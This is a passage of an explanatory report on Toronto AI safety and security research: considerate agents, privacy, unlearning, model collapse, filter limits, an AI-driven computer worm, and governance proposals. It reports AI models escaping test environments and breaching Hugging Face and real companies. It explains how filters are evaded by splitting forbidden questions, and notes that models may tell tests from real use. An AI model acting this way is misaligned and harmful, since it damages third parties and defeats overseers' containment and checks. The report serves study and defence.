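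The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What's Happening* confirms that economists, political scientists and technologists met again in Berkeley in spring 2026. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* had announced talks by Krueger on the mechanics of pausing AGI and by Seb Krier on "Coasian Bargaining at Scale". Coasian bargaining, named after the economist Ronald Coase, is negotiation between the people who cause a harm and those who suffer it. It is one way AI advisers might help their owners coordinate.

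The workshops have brought people from several disciplines to a subject that had few specialists, and have produced arguments that others can develop or dispute. They have not produced an agreed plan or a set of forecasts that could be checked in five years to see whose theory was right.

### Agents that avoid side effects

McIlraith works on a much smaller version of Duvenaud's problem, in which a machine does its job but leaves the people around it less able to do theirs. The Schwartz Reisman Institute describes her field as sequential decision making, which means choosing a series of actions when each one affects what is possible later.

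Instructions always leave things out. Someone who tells a robot to fetch a parcel will not think to add that it must not break a vase, block a corridor or lock a colleague's tools away. One approach is to penalise the robot for any change it was not told to make, but then it might not move a chair out of its way, and it would have no reason to make a change that helped somebody.

In *Be Considerate* (2022), Parand Alizadeh Alamdari, Toryn Klassen, Rodrigo Toro Icarte and McIlraith proposed that the agent should consider what others will be able to achieve after it has acted. In its simplest form, the agent maximises

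own reward + α × expected future reward of others.

The number α sets how much the agent cares about others. At zero it is entirely selfish.

Suppose a hospital robot gets 10 points for delivering a parcel and loses 1 point for each step. The short route takes four steps but leaves a trolley blocking a corridor, while the long route takes six and keeps the corridor clear. A nurse has an even chance of needing that corridor for her next job. She gets 8 points if she can do the job and none if the trolley stops her, so her expected score is 4 if the robot blocks the corridor and 8 if it doesn't.

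| Route | Robot's score | Nurse's expected score | Total if α = 0 | Total if α = 0.25 | Total if α = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short, corridor blocked | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Long, corridor clear | 4 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 12 |

The robot takes the long route only if α is above 0.5, and it doesn't need a rule about corridors to do so. It would also have a reason to move a trolley that somebody else had left in the corridor, if the nurse gained more from this than the robot lost.

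Averaging an action's effects across several people can hide harm to one of them. An action that left one nurse with 16 points and another with none would have the same average as one that gave both 8. The researchers therefore offered different ways to measure the effect on others, and a designer could choose one that protects whoever fares worst. The designer cannot derive that choice or the value of α from mathematics, because both depend on how much inconvenience to one person is acceptable for the benefit of another.

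The same group has applied the idea in other settings. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022) covers programs that work out a complete plan in advance, and defines a side effect by how the plan changes other agents' ability to reach their own goals. *Epistemic Side Effects* (2023) extends this to what people know. For example, a robot that tidies a patient's pills into a cupboard damages nothing, but it leaves the patient with a false belief about where the pills are.

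*Be Considerate* tested its method in gridworlds, small simulated maps made of squares, where a researcher can specify who else is present and what they might want. A robot in a real hospital would have to estimate both, and it could easily overlook a visitor or misjudge what a patient needed. The method clearly describes what considerate behaviour would involve, but there is much less evidence that it would work for an AI agent operating on the internet.

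It also doesn't cover Duvenaud's concerns. When a company replaces one employee with software, the effect on everyone else's bargaining power is too small and indirect for an agent to calculate, but the combined effect of millions of such decisions could be huge. The company also sets α, and if considerate agents are slower, as the robot is on the long route, competition will push companies towards selfish ones.

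### Access to Anthropic and independence from it

Grosse and Duvenaud were working at Anthropic when the University of Toronto appointed them to their Schwartz Reisman chairs in 2024, according to the university's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute*. Grosse still works there, but Duvenaud has finished his sabbatical, as the research group Forethought notes. Duvenaud's work at Anthropic included evaluating whether advanced models have dangerous abilities.

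For Grosse's research, such access is close to essential. Computing an influence function requires a model's parameters and training text, and companies rarely give outsiders either. The three core researchers on the 2023 paper, Grosse, Juhan Bae and Cem Anil, belonged to the University of Toronto and Vector. They published it with Anthropic, whose staff built much of the infrastructure.

However, other scientists cannot repeat the experiment on the same model and data. A company can also influence research without falsifying anything, by deciding which questions get computing time or which results are too sensitive to publish. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has suppressed work by either man, but outsiders would not normally hear of an unpublished paper.

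Publishing the method is a partial safeguard because outside researchers can then test it. The Singapore group did not need Anthropic's permission to test influence functions and report that they often failed. Experiments on open models with public training data would also help, even if those models are smaller than the best commercial ones. Grosse's colleague Nicolas Papernot wants universities to test powerful models before their release, which would give more researchers access without making them employees.

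Duvenaud's writing gives some reason to think he has kept his independence. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, which is an awkward conclusion for any company that presents alignment as the way to make its products safe. But the paper attributes the problem to competition in general rather than to any particular company's decisions. A study concluding that Anthropic had released a model too early would be a harder test of his independence.

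Grosse sees the university's role as asking more fundamental questions. In the 2024 announcement, he said academics could do forward-looking research that was not on any one company's critical path but would help safety work at many companies. His papers on attribution fit that description, since any developer can use their methods.

### Jacob Tsimerman's institute

In July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal and announced that he would work on AI safety at OpenAI. He told the Toronto Star that the best place for him to do that work was inside a machine learning laboratory, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*. But by September he had become scientific director of a new non-profit, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), in the San Francisco Bay Area.

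Reports differ on whether Tsimerman went to work at OpenAI. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, says that he took leave from the university to work there. Jackson, in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, says that Tsimerman founded MAISI instead of taking the job. He co-founded the institute with Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley. It plans to cooperate with OpenAI and other laboratories but does not belong to any of them.

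Tsimerman and Critch wrote a paper together in 2025 on the ways AI could lead to the death of all or nearly all of humanity. Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026) describes some of its scenarios. In one, AI systems are indifferent to people and crowd out food production. In others, they deliberately turn on humanity, or countries use them to fight wars of unprecedented destruction. The first is close to the extreme case in "Gradual Disempowerment", where people can no longer afford necessities.

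MAISI aims to quantify such risks with methods that other researchers can reuse. It has not yet published a list of quantities, but Tsimerman's questions suggest what they might be. In Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, he asked how to determine from the "pile of numbers" in a neural network what it has learned and how it makes decisions. Globes' *כוכב המתמטיקה שחושש מבינה מלאכותית אך הצטרף ל־OpenAI* (2026) adds two more: how to make AI systems get along with one another and with people, and how to prove mathematically that they are not secretly plotting.

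Tsimerman criticizes how developers now check their models. He told New Scientist that they ask the model to be good, check whether it is, and leave it at that if it behaves well for long enough. Such testing can still miss many failures. If a model passes all of 1,000 independent tests, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time, but that still allows almost 3,000 failures in a million conversations. Even this limit holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model cannot tell the two apart.

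Tsimerman (2026), *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, argues that mathematics is worth applying to AI because it can describe the theoretical foundations of a technology precisely and reproducibly. He would prefer controlled conditions in which a model cannot carry out certain operations until some other requirement is met, though he admits that this is far easier said than done. A proof would be stronger than any number of tests, but it would cover only what mathematicians had managed to define. "The model never sends data to an outside address" is already a precise statement, but making "The model is not plotting" precise may be harder than proving it.

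MAISI plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the Bay Area for a semester at a time, starting in January 2027. They will hold seminars and working groups as a mathematics department would, but will publish lecture notes or blog posts when peer review would take too long. Skipping peer review suits a field that changes every few months, though it removes a check on mistakes. The institute has US$10 million from Coefficient Giving, one of LawZero's first donors, and is looking for more. If each visitor cost US$150,000 a semester, 30 visitors would use up the money in a little over two semesters.

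Toronto's best-known mathematician is on loan to an American institute, but Toronto is also training students in AI safety. Yevgeny Liokumovich is teaching a University of Toronto graduate course called Mathematics for AI Safety from September to December 2026, according to the Fields Institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course*. It has room for 60 students, twice as many people as MAISI plans to host in a semester.

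## What has Toronto's machine learning security research found?

Toronto's machine learning security researchers have found ways to limit what an AI model reveals about the people in its training data, and to delete someone's data from a model without retraining it from scratch. They have also found that filters on a model's answers can't stop every misuse, and that free models are already capable enough to drive a computer worm.

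Most of this work comes from Nicolas Papernot and his group, the CleverHans Lab. Papernot is an associate professor of engineering and computer science at the University of Toronto, holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair at the Vector Institute, and co-directs the CAISI Research Program.

### Why assume an adversary?

Much alignment research measures a model's average behavior. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a million is almost perfect by that measure, but an attacker who finds the prompt can use it every day and share it with others. Papernot told Brooks (2024), in *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program*, that his group studies AI in the presence of malicious people to get "a worst-case perspective". In a draft on AI security policy, ekr (2026) gives the same reason, that models sometimes misbehave by accident but an attacker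 who controls the input can deliberately make them misbehave.

Papernot took this approach before he came to Toronto. In 2016, he and colleagues attacked companies' online image classifiers without seeing how they worked inside. They sent in images, recorded the classifiers' answers and used those answers to train an imitation. They then looked for small changes to an image that fooled the imitation. The same changes fooled one company's classifier 84% of the time. Papernot writes in *Nicolas Papernot*, a Steacie Prize profile, that such results showed the threat was no longer hypothetical.

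A defence that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. Security researchers therefore prefer a guarantee, a proof that no attacker can do better than a stated limit under certain assumptions. Guarantees are easier to obtain for privacy than for good behaviour, because privacy has an exact definition.

### How private training protects one person

Several hospitals can train a model together without pooling their records. Each hospital uses its own records to compute how the model should change, and sends only that change, the gradient, to a central server. Papernot's group showed that these gradients can still reveal the records.

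In the simplest case, one unit of the network multiplies an input *x* by a weight and adds a constant. If the network trains on a single record, the gradient for the weight is the error signal times *x*, and the gradient for the constant is the error signal alone. If the server receives 7.7 and 0.2, dividing the first by the second gives the patient's temperature, 38.5 degrees. Averaging the gradients over many patients hides the individual values, but a dishonest server operator can alter the model so that some units respond to only one record.

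Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and other computer scientists introduced in 2006, limits such leaks. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ in one person's record. A randomised training method *M* is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*) + δ.

The same must hold with *D* and *D′* swapped. The number ε limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any result, and δ is a very small allowance for cases where that limit fails. Anything an attacker sees in the model would therefore have been nearly as likely without that person's record.

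Suppose an attacker starts out 50% sure that a certain patient's record was in the data. If δ is zero, the most certain the attacker can become after studying the model is e^ε / (1 + e^ε):

| ε | e^ε | Attacker's greatest possible certainty |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

These are worst-case limits, and real attackers usually learn much less. But a company that advertises "differential privacy" with an ε of 8 guarantees very little.

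Papernot and colleagues at Google proposed one way to meet the definition in 2016, known as PATE:

1. Divide the private records among, say, 250 models, so that each record trains only one of them.
2. Let the models vote on the correct label for a new, public example.
3. Add random noise to the vote counts and release only the winning label.
4. Train a new model on the public examples with these labels, and publish only that model.

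One patient's record can change only one vote. If 200 of the 250 models call a tumour benign, changing one vote is very unlikely to change the result. If the vote is 126 to 124, the noise may decide the result, and the label may be wrong. On handwritten digits, the private model was 98.0% accurate with an ε of about 2, compared with 99.2% for an ordinary model. The drop in accuracy is small, but reading digits is an easy task.

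Large models normally get their privacy guarantee from another method, which caps the influence of each training example and adds noise to the gradients. In 2025, Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters. It performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee covered each passage of text, not each person, so someone who appeared in hundreds of passages had much weaker protection.

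Differential privacy doesn't hide general facts. If a model learns that smokers have more heart attacks, an insurer can use this against a smoker who was never in the data. The limits on privacy loss, written as ε, also add up when researchers reuse the same records, so ten analyses with an ε of 0.5 each could together have an ε of 5.

### Making a model forget

Papernot's privacy research led him to machine unlearning, which means removing the effect of particular data from a trained model. European law lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data, but deleting a record from a database does not remove what a model has learned from it. The safest remedy is to retrain the model without the record, which is very expensive for a large model.

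In 2019, Lucas Bourtoule, David Lie, Papernot and others proposed a cheaper method called SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated":

1. Split the data into equal parts, or shards.
2. Train a separate model on each shard.
3. Combine the models' answers, for example by a majority vote.
4. When someone asks for deletion, remove their record and retrain only the model that used it.

With 20 equal shards, deleting one record takes, on average, about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining. The researchers also feed each shard to its model in slices and save a copy of the model before adding each one, so they can go back to the copy from just before the deleted record. With many slices, this cuts the computation by about another third, to roughly a thirtieth of full retraining.

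The savings shrink when requests arrive together. If 20 people with records scattered at random ask on the same day, the expected share of shards to retrain is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 100 people it is over 99%. If a company could predict who was most likely to ask, it could reduce this problem by putting their records in the same shards.

In the researchers' tests, SISA handled deletions 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs with 1,000 categories, it was only 1.36 times faster.

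Accuracy suffers because each of the 20 models learns from only 5% of the data. If a hospital has records of 40 patients with a rare disease, each model trains on about two of them, and voting does not help much if none of the models learns to recognise the disease. The loss was small on simple tasks with up to about 20 shards but much larger on ImageNet. Starting from a model already trained on other pictures recovered much of the loss, but SISA could not then remove what that model had learned from them.

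These problems are worse for large language models. Twenty models that each read a twentieth of the text would probably be much weaker than one model that read everything, and running all 20 for every answer would be slow and costly. A person's details may also appear in news articles, forum posts and copies of both, so a developer would first have to find them all. Papernot and three colleagues presented a faster method for language models in 2025, but it removes only data used to adapt a model to a particular task, not data from the much larger body of text that the model learned from first.

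### Could anyone check that a company had deleted the data?

Anvith Thudi, Papernot and colleagues showed in a 2022 paper that training a model with or without a given record can produce the same parameters. Inspecting the model therefore may not reveal that a company broke its promise to delete someone's data. An auditor also needs evidence of how the company trained the model.

Lie's older research on trusted hardware could help. In 2000, while at Stanford, he and colleagues designed a processor that could keep a program's code and data secret even from the operating system. Many processors now offer a similar protected area and can sign a record of which program ran there. In principle, a hospital could use this signed record to prove that it had retrained the right shard, without showing the auditor anyone's files. But it would not prove that the hospital had destroyed every copy of the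 old model.

Graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, can also have security flaws. U of T News' *Cybersecurity* lists one discovered by Gururaj Saileshwar and two students at the University of Toronto, who showed that an attacker sharing such a chip could change single bits in another user's memory. In one common number format, changing the most significant bit of the exponent turns a model weight of 0.01 into about 655. Changing a single bit cut one image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Error correction can prevent this, but it slows the chip somewhat and uses some of its memory.

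### Does training on AI output ruin AI models?

In July 2024, Ilia Shumailov, Papernot and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained on text generated by earlier models got worse over several generations. The researchers called this decline model collapse and found that rare content disappeared first.

Suppose 1% of a model's training texts are in a rare dialect, and the model then writes 100 texts to train its successor. The chance that none of them is in the dialect is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If that happens, the successor has no examples of the dialect to learn from and cannot pass it on. With 1,000 texts the chance falls to about 0.004%, so larger samples slow this loss. Models also make mistakes, which their successors learn as if they were facts.

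The researchers tested this by training a small language model from Meta on Wikipedia articles, then training each new generation on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval churches produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But the damage was minor when the researchers kept 10% of the original articles in the training data.

News reports often presented collapse as the likely fate of AI in general. But Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues had already responded in April 2024 to a draft of the study, which came out in 2023. They argued that collapse depended on an unrealistic assumption, that each generation throws away all earlier data. The internet still contains the text people wrote before ChatGPT, and new AI text is added to it. In a simple statistical model, the extra error after *n* generations grows in proportion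 to *n* if new data replaces the old. If the data accumulates, the error is at most proportional to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²,

which never exceeds 1.65. After ten generations, the two figures are 10 and 1.55. The team found the same difference in experiments with models that generate text, images and molecules.

Elvis Dohmatob and others showed in 2024 that accumulated AI text can still do harm, because even a small, fixed share of it can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Developers can also filter AI text or keep only answers they can check, such as working code. The *Nature* result is best read as a warning about training on unfiltered output while discarding human data, which few developers have reason to do.

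### Why filters cannot stop every misuse

David Glukhov, Papernot and colleagues argued in 2023 that no filter on a model's answers can catch everything harmful. Users can ask for an answer in a form the filter cannot read, or split a forbidden question into harmless ones.

Suppose a restaurant's chatbot must not reveal the recipe for a sauce, and there are 1,024 possible recipes. A customer with an allergy has good reason to ask whether the sauce contains nuts. But ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the recipe, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A filter that only looks for the full recipe would allow all ten. A filter that tracked the whole conversation would do better, but the customer could get around it by asking some of the questions from a second account.

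In a paper the following year, the group proposed measuring how much a set of answers helps the user infer the forbidden information. As with differential privacy, the leaks from separate answers can add up. A developer could limit the total by making the answers vaguer, but this would also make them less useful to the person with the allergy.

The argument rules out perfect filters, but imperfect ones can still make misuse slower and easier to notice. A user also has to know which questions to ask and how to combine the answers, which is hard for the novices many safeguards are meant to stop. The argument matters even less for tools like Mila's suicide prevention guardrail, because people in distress are usually not trying to defeat it.

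No filter helps once someone can download the model and remove its safeguards. Papernot's group turned to that problem in its best-known study.

### The 2026 computer worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone clicking on anything. Ordinary worms follow a fixed script. WannaCry, for instance, spread to more than 300,000 machines in 2017 through one software flaw, and patching that flaw could stop it. On 2 June 2026, Papernot, Jonas Guan and four colleagues reported that a freely available AI model could drive a worm that works out a different attack for each machine, so no single patch would stop it.

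The researchers ran a prototype worm 15 times on a simulated company network of 33 machines. According to *A new AI-powered computer worm* (Goldman, 2026), it broke into nearly three-quarters of the machines in a week, on average, and established a lasting presence on nearly two-thirds, without human help. It ran its own reasoning on the computers it took over, so each new infection would cost an attacker almost nothing.

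The worm used known flaws and human errors such as weak passwords. It did not discover new flaws, which Anthropic's Claude Mythos can do. Goldman reports that the worm could also learn about recently discovered flaws from public security notices. The University of Toronto's own account, *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*, describes this more cautiously, as a possibility if a worm had internet access.

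The researchers kept the test network separate from the internet and removed details that could help an attacker, including the name of the model. Before publishing, they told national science, security and defence bodies about the findings and asked how to release them responsibly. Papernot said he wanted to give the public a chance to prepare, because others were already working on such worms in private.

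Outsiders cannot fully check the experiment because the researchers kept secret which model they used. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns* noted that the paper had also not been peer reviewed when it appeared.

Gary McGraw, who runs a non-profit devoted to AI security, called the result "bigger than Mythos", because anyone can obtain the kind of model the worm used. Other specialists doubted that the worm would work as well outside the laboratory. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' defences for a living, told Goldman that the targets were intentionally vulnerable, whereas real companies monitor their networks and put barriers in an attacker's way. The worm would also have to move large model files between computers, which security staff could notice. Dan Lahav of the security company Irregular said that AI systems are often clumsy and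 could set off alarms, according to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), a New York Times report.

The study is therefore good evidence that such a worm is possible, but much weaker evidence of how far one would spread. Fifteen runs on one network are little guide to what would happen at a hospital or bank with different defences. The experiment does not establish the university's claim that every online device is a potential target, although O'Reilly expects smaller and better models to reduce the defenders' advantage.

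The researchers disagree with restricting free models, which would be the obvious response. Papernot thinks the solution will involve more open models of all sizes and more openness from the companies that build the most powerful ones. Lie, who reviewed the paper but did not work on the prototype, wanted Anthropic to share Mythos more widely so that more people could find and fix flaws. OpenAI has also called for AI companies and governments to give defenders tools, money and practical help, especially those with small budgets.

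Wider access favours defenders only if they fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. A large bank may manage that, but a small clinic with an old scanner and no security staff probably won't.

### Should universities test models before release?

Papernot has called for universities to investigate powerful new models for cybersecurity threats before the public can use them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute quotes him describing universities as a "transparency bridge".

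Papernot's case depends on incentives. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he compared AI with the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's diesel cars reduced their emissions during official tests and polluted more on the road. An AI company could likewise choose the tests on which its model looks safest. According to the University of Toronto, Papernot also expects that companies, hospitals and governments will increasingly have to give evidence that their models comply with the law. Such evidence would be more convincing from someone who does not profit from the model.

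Universities may not have the resources to provide independent testing. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, supports such testing but writes that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that almost 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to industry. Even specialist testers are struggling, and some told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that companies were giving them much less time with new models before release.

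Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research body, warned that thieves or hostile states could exploit the access that outside testers receive, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. A university department with many visitors and students would be harder to protect than a specialist laboratory. But RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* calls independent evaluators "invaluable" and aims to make their access safer.

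Tests can also cause damage. During a safety evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A university that tested similar models would need very strong containment, and might be liable if the containment failed.

These objections are reasons to start with a few well-protected university centres and to guarantee them computing time that does not depend on the company being tested. They do not remove the conflict of interest that Papernot describes. Testers would also need the right to publish their findings or report them to a regulator, because otherwise a company could ignore a bad result.

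### The academics' letter on AI and cybersecurity

On 13 October 2026, academics from more than 30 countries published an open letter about AI models that had escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and leaders of the Schwartz Reisman Institute. An early news agency report counted more than 200 signatories. One version of the letter lists 420 names, and InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reported 499 by 19 October.

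The *October 2026 Open Letter from the Scientific Community on AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) makes these recommendations:

- Organisations that develop, test or deploy models capable of cyberattacks should start by disconnecting them from the internet, which engineers call airgapping.
- A new international body should set standards for models that need more access.
- Organisations should report containment failures to that body, which would eventually make them public.

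Recent incidents support the advice on airgapping. InfoCom reports that Anthropic looked through more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had breached a real company. Two of the three companies learned of the breach only when Anthropic told them. A testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet by mistake, and disconnecting the computers would probably have prevented all three breaches.

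LeCun, who did not sign the letter, has argued that recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and not existential risk, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, a Reuters report published by CNA. His objection is weaker than it appears, because the letter also describes the incidents as possible lapses in ordinary security, and its advice on airgapping would make sense even if no model ever had goals of its own.

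The proposed body is more controversial. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reports that the American government opposes binding rules that might slow innovation. Without American support, an international body would have little power over the companies behind most of these incidents. Companies might also hide failures to avoid bad publicity, so the body would need legal authority or a way to protect companies that reported promptly.

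Airgapping also has practical drawbacks. A disconnected model cannot search the web or use online tools, so tests may miss dangers that appear only when a model has that access. Customers would not buy a disconnected agent to book their travel or maintain their websites. The signatories therefore present airgapping as a starting point and accept that more research is needed to find safe ways to give models more access.

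Their advice also depends on an organisation controlling the model. Papernot's worm ran on a model that anyone could download, and an attacker releasing a similar worm would have no reason to disconnect it.

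## What does the Schwartz Reisman Institute add on AI governance?

The Schwartz Reisman Institute adds research on who should make the rules for AI and who should check that companies follow them. Its first director, the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield, proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. Canada has not adopted her proposal, and the federal government's only attempt at a general AI law never passed. David Lie, who became director in July 2024, has given safety and security more prominence, though many of the institute's members study racism, labour or trust instead.

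### How regulatory markets would work

Hadfield developed the idea with Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. They start from a shortage of expertise. Civil servants rarely know enough about AI to write detailed technical rules, and the technology changes while they learn. Companies know more, but they have reasons to write rules that suit themselves. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) proposes to bring money and talent to the problem by creating a market for regulation:

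1. The government decides what outcome AI companies must achieve.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show how they would achieve it.
3. The law requires each AI company to pay for the services of a licensed regulator, but the company chooses which one.
4. The regulator writes the detailed rules and checks that its clients follow them.
5. The government monitors the results and can withdraw a regulator's licence.

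The first step is the main difference from self-regulation, because the companies don't decide what counts as safe enough.

Suppose a government wants self-driving delivery vans to cause no more than one serious collision per 10 million kilometres. It licenses three regulators, which use different methods. After a year, it compares their clients' records:

| Regulator's method | Distance driven by clients | Collisions allowed | Collisions recorded |
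|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tests software updates in a simulator | 400 million km | 40 | 31 |
| Studies near misses on the vans' cameras | 200 million km | 20 | 12 |
| Mostly reviews paperwork | 100 million km | 10 | 25 |

If the paperwork regulator's clients were meeting the target, the chance of 25 or more collisions would be less than one in 10,000. The government could suspend that regulator's licence, and its clients would have to hire another. Officials would not need to understand how the simulator or camera analysis worked.

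### Would companies choose the weakest regulator?

A lenient regulator would probably charge less and demand fewer changes, so a strict one could lose its clients. Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid rating agencies to grade their securities and could switch to a more generous agency.

Hadfield and Clark answer that the government must regulate the regulators. A lenient regulator might attract clients at first, but it would lose its licence when those clients missed the target. Regulators would then compete to find cheaper ways of meeting the target rather than compete on leniency.

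This works for delivery vans because collisions are common enough to count, but it works much less well for catastrophic risk. Suppose the government allowed each AI company a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe. A regulator with ten clients that met this limit would expect one catastrophe every 100,000 years. Even if its clients were 1,000 times more dangerous than allowed, it would on average go a century without a catastrophe. The government would need another way to judge the regulator, such as secretly submitting a model with a known dangerous ability to see whether the regulator found it.

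How governments pay regulators also matters. In 2023, Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han built a mathematical model of a regulatory market. They warned against government rewards that regulators earn only by catching unsafe behaviour. AI companies would adjust their behaviour to how hard the regulators were looking, which would give regulators little reason to develop better tests. The researchers recommended rewarding regulators unless the regulators had missed something they should have found. This is a better incentive, but it still depends on someone discovering what the regulators missed.

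The market for the most powerful AI models may also be too small. Only a handful of companies build them, so a regulator could depend on one client for most of its income. It would then find it hard to be strict with that client, whatever the government's rules were.

Hadfield and Clark accept in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that the system will not work in every circumstance. They also note that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, came to support a market in AI testing companies after long preferring to leave regulation to industry. His support could mean that the idea appeals to people who usually oppose regulation, or that some of them expect private regulators to be lenient.

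A regulatory market depends heavily on how the government uses its powers. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) describes regulatory markets as a possible framework for policies ranging from complete self-governance to compulsory rules with penalties. In 2025, California's legislature considered a related bill, SB 813, under which the state would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. The bill did not pass that year.

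### The institute under David Lie

The first research leaders at Hadfield's Schwartz Reisman Institute came from the social sciences and humanities as well as computer science. According to the institute's *Research Leadership Team*, they would help give the world new "technical, regulatory, and governance tools".

Hadfield stepped down as director at the end of 2023 and later moved to Johns Hopkins University in the United States. Kelly Lyons served as interim director until Lie began a four-year term on 1 July 2024. He told the University of Toronto that one of his top priorities was to make the university and the institute Canada's main place for AI safety research and discussion, and perhaps the world's. He also said AI systems were starting to do things nobody had anticipated, and that cybersecurity methods would be critical to dealing with this.

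The change is clearest in the institute's professorships. Hadfield, a legal scholar, held the Schwartz Reisman Chair in Technology and Society while she was director. David Duvenaud and Roger Grosse, who now hold chairs with that title, are computer scientists who work on AI safety. Duvenaud wants the institute to be a "centre of gravity" where academics, companies and officials meet before a policy debate begins, so its members already have some credibility when governments need advice.

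The Schwartz Reisman Institute names three subjects in its summary of the 2025–2028 strategic plan: safe AI systems, data integrity and the social impacts of technology. To advance the plan, it has appointed a new Advisory Board and created its first Scientific Advisory Committee. Their members come from AI research, law, philosophy, public policy and industry. Bruce Schneier, an American security expert known for his books on privacy and trust, joined the institute as a visiting policy fellow for 2025–26.

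The Schwartz Reisman Institute still studies subjects other than safety. Its *Eight research leads drive SRI's mission forward with new projects* lists trust, creative teaching, AI agents, democratic fairness and relationships between people and machines among the subjects for 2025–26. The institute and Purdue University in Indiana share US$3.6 million for a three-year project on whether AI can support human well-being.

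Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave the institute a smaller sum of US$700,000. The foundation is a major funder of AI safety and takes advice from Coefficient Giving, which also supported LawZero and Jacob Tsimerman's institute. The gift would pay one postdoctoral researcher for about ten years at C$90,000 a year.

### Geoffrey Hinton's warnings

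The institute's best-known safety advocate is its strategic advisor, Geoffrey Hinton. He left Google in May 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how his words affected the company, though he said Google had behaved responsibly. Like Bengio, he had recently concluded that AI could overtake people much sooner than he had expected.

Hinton has since spoken to politicians, journalists and general audiences. In December 2024, the month he received the Nobel Prize in Physics, he told BBC radio that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within 30 years. In October 2025, he and Bengio signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it.

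His Nobel Prize makes people listen, but it does not make his probability estimates more reliable, since no one has data on extinction by AI. He speaks for himself, and other members of the institute are free to disagree.

### What people in 21 countries thought

In October and November 2023, the institute and the university's Policy, Elections and Representation Lab surveyed more than 1,000 people in each of 21 countries, in 12 languages, and received nearly 24,000 responses. Peter Loewen, a political scientist and then an associate director of the institute, led the project.

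The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New SRI/PEARL survey now published, reveals worldwide public opinion about AI* reports that half of the respondents supported developing AI. People in China, India, Indonesia and Kenya were especially positive, while those in Canada, France, the United States and Britain were among the most negative. Although 73% of respondents felt they understood what AI was, only 30% had heard of deepfakes, realistic fake recordings made with AI.

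Respondents preferred technology companies to any other body as the regulator of AI, yet only 21% said, when asked directly, that they trusted those companies to regulate themselves. One possible explanation is that people may choose companies from a list because they think companies understand AI better than governments do, without trusting them to act against their own interests.

That combination would fit Hadfield's proposal quite well, because a private regulator could have technical knowledge without being the company it checks. But the published findings do not cover opinions on licensed private regulators, so the survey is not evidence that people want them.

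If each national sample were random, 1,000 responses would give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, small enough to detect large differences between countries. The worldwide averages are harder to interpret because, unless researchers adjust for population, similar sample sizes give Portugal's 10 million people as much influence as India's 1.4 billion.

The data also comes from the first year after ChatGPT's release, when 63% of respondents had heard of the chatbot. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, a newer survey of 25 countries, found that more people were concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. It also found that more people trusted their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China. Pew compared governments with one another, so its results do not show whether people still prefer companies.

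### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

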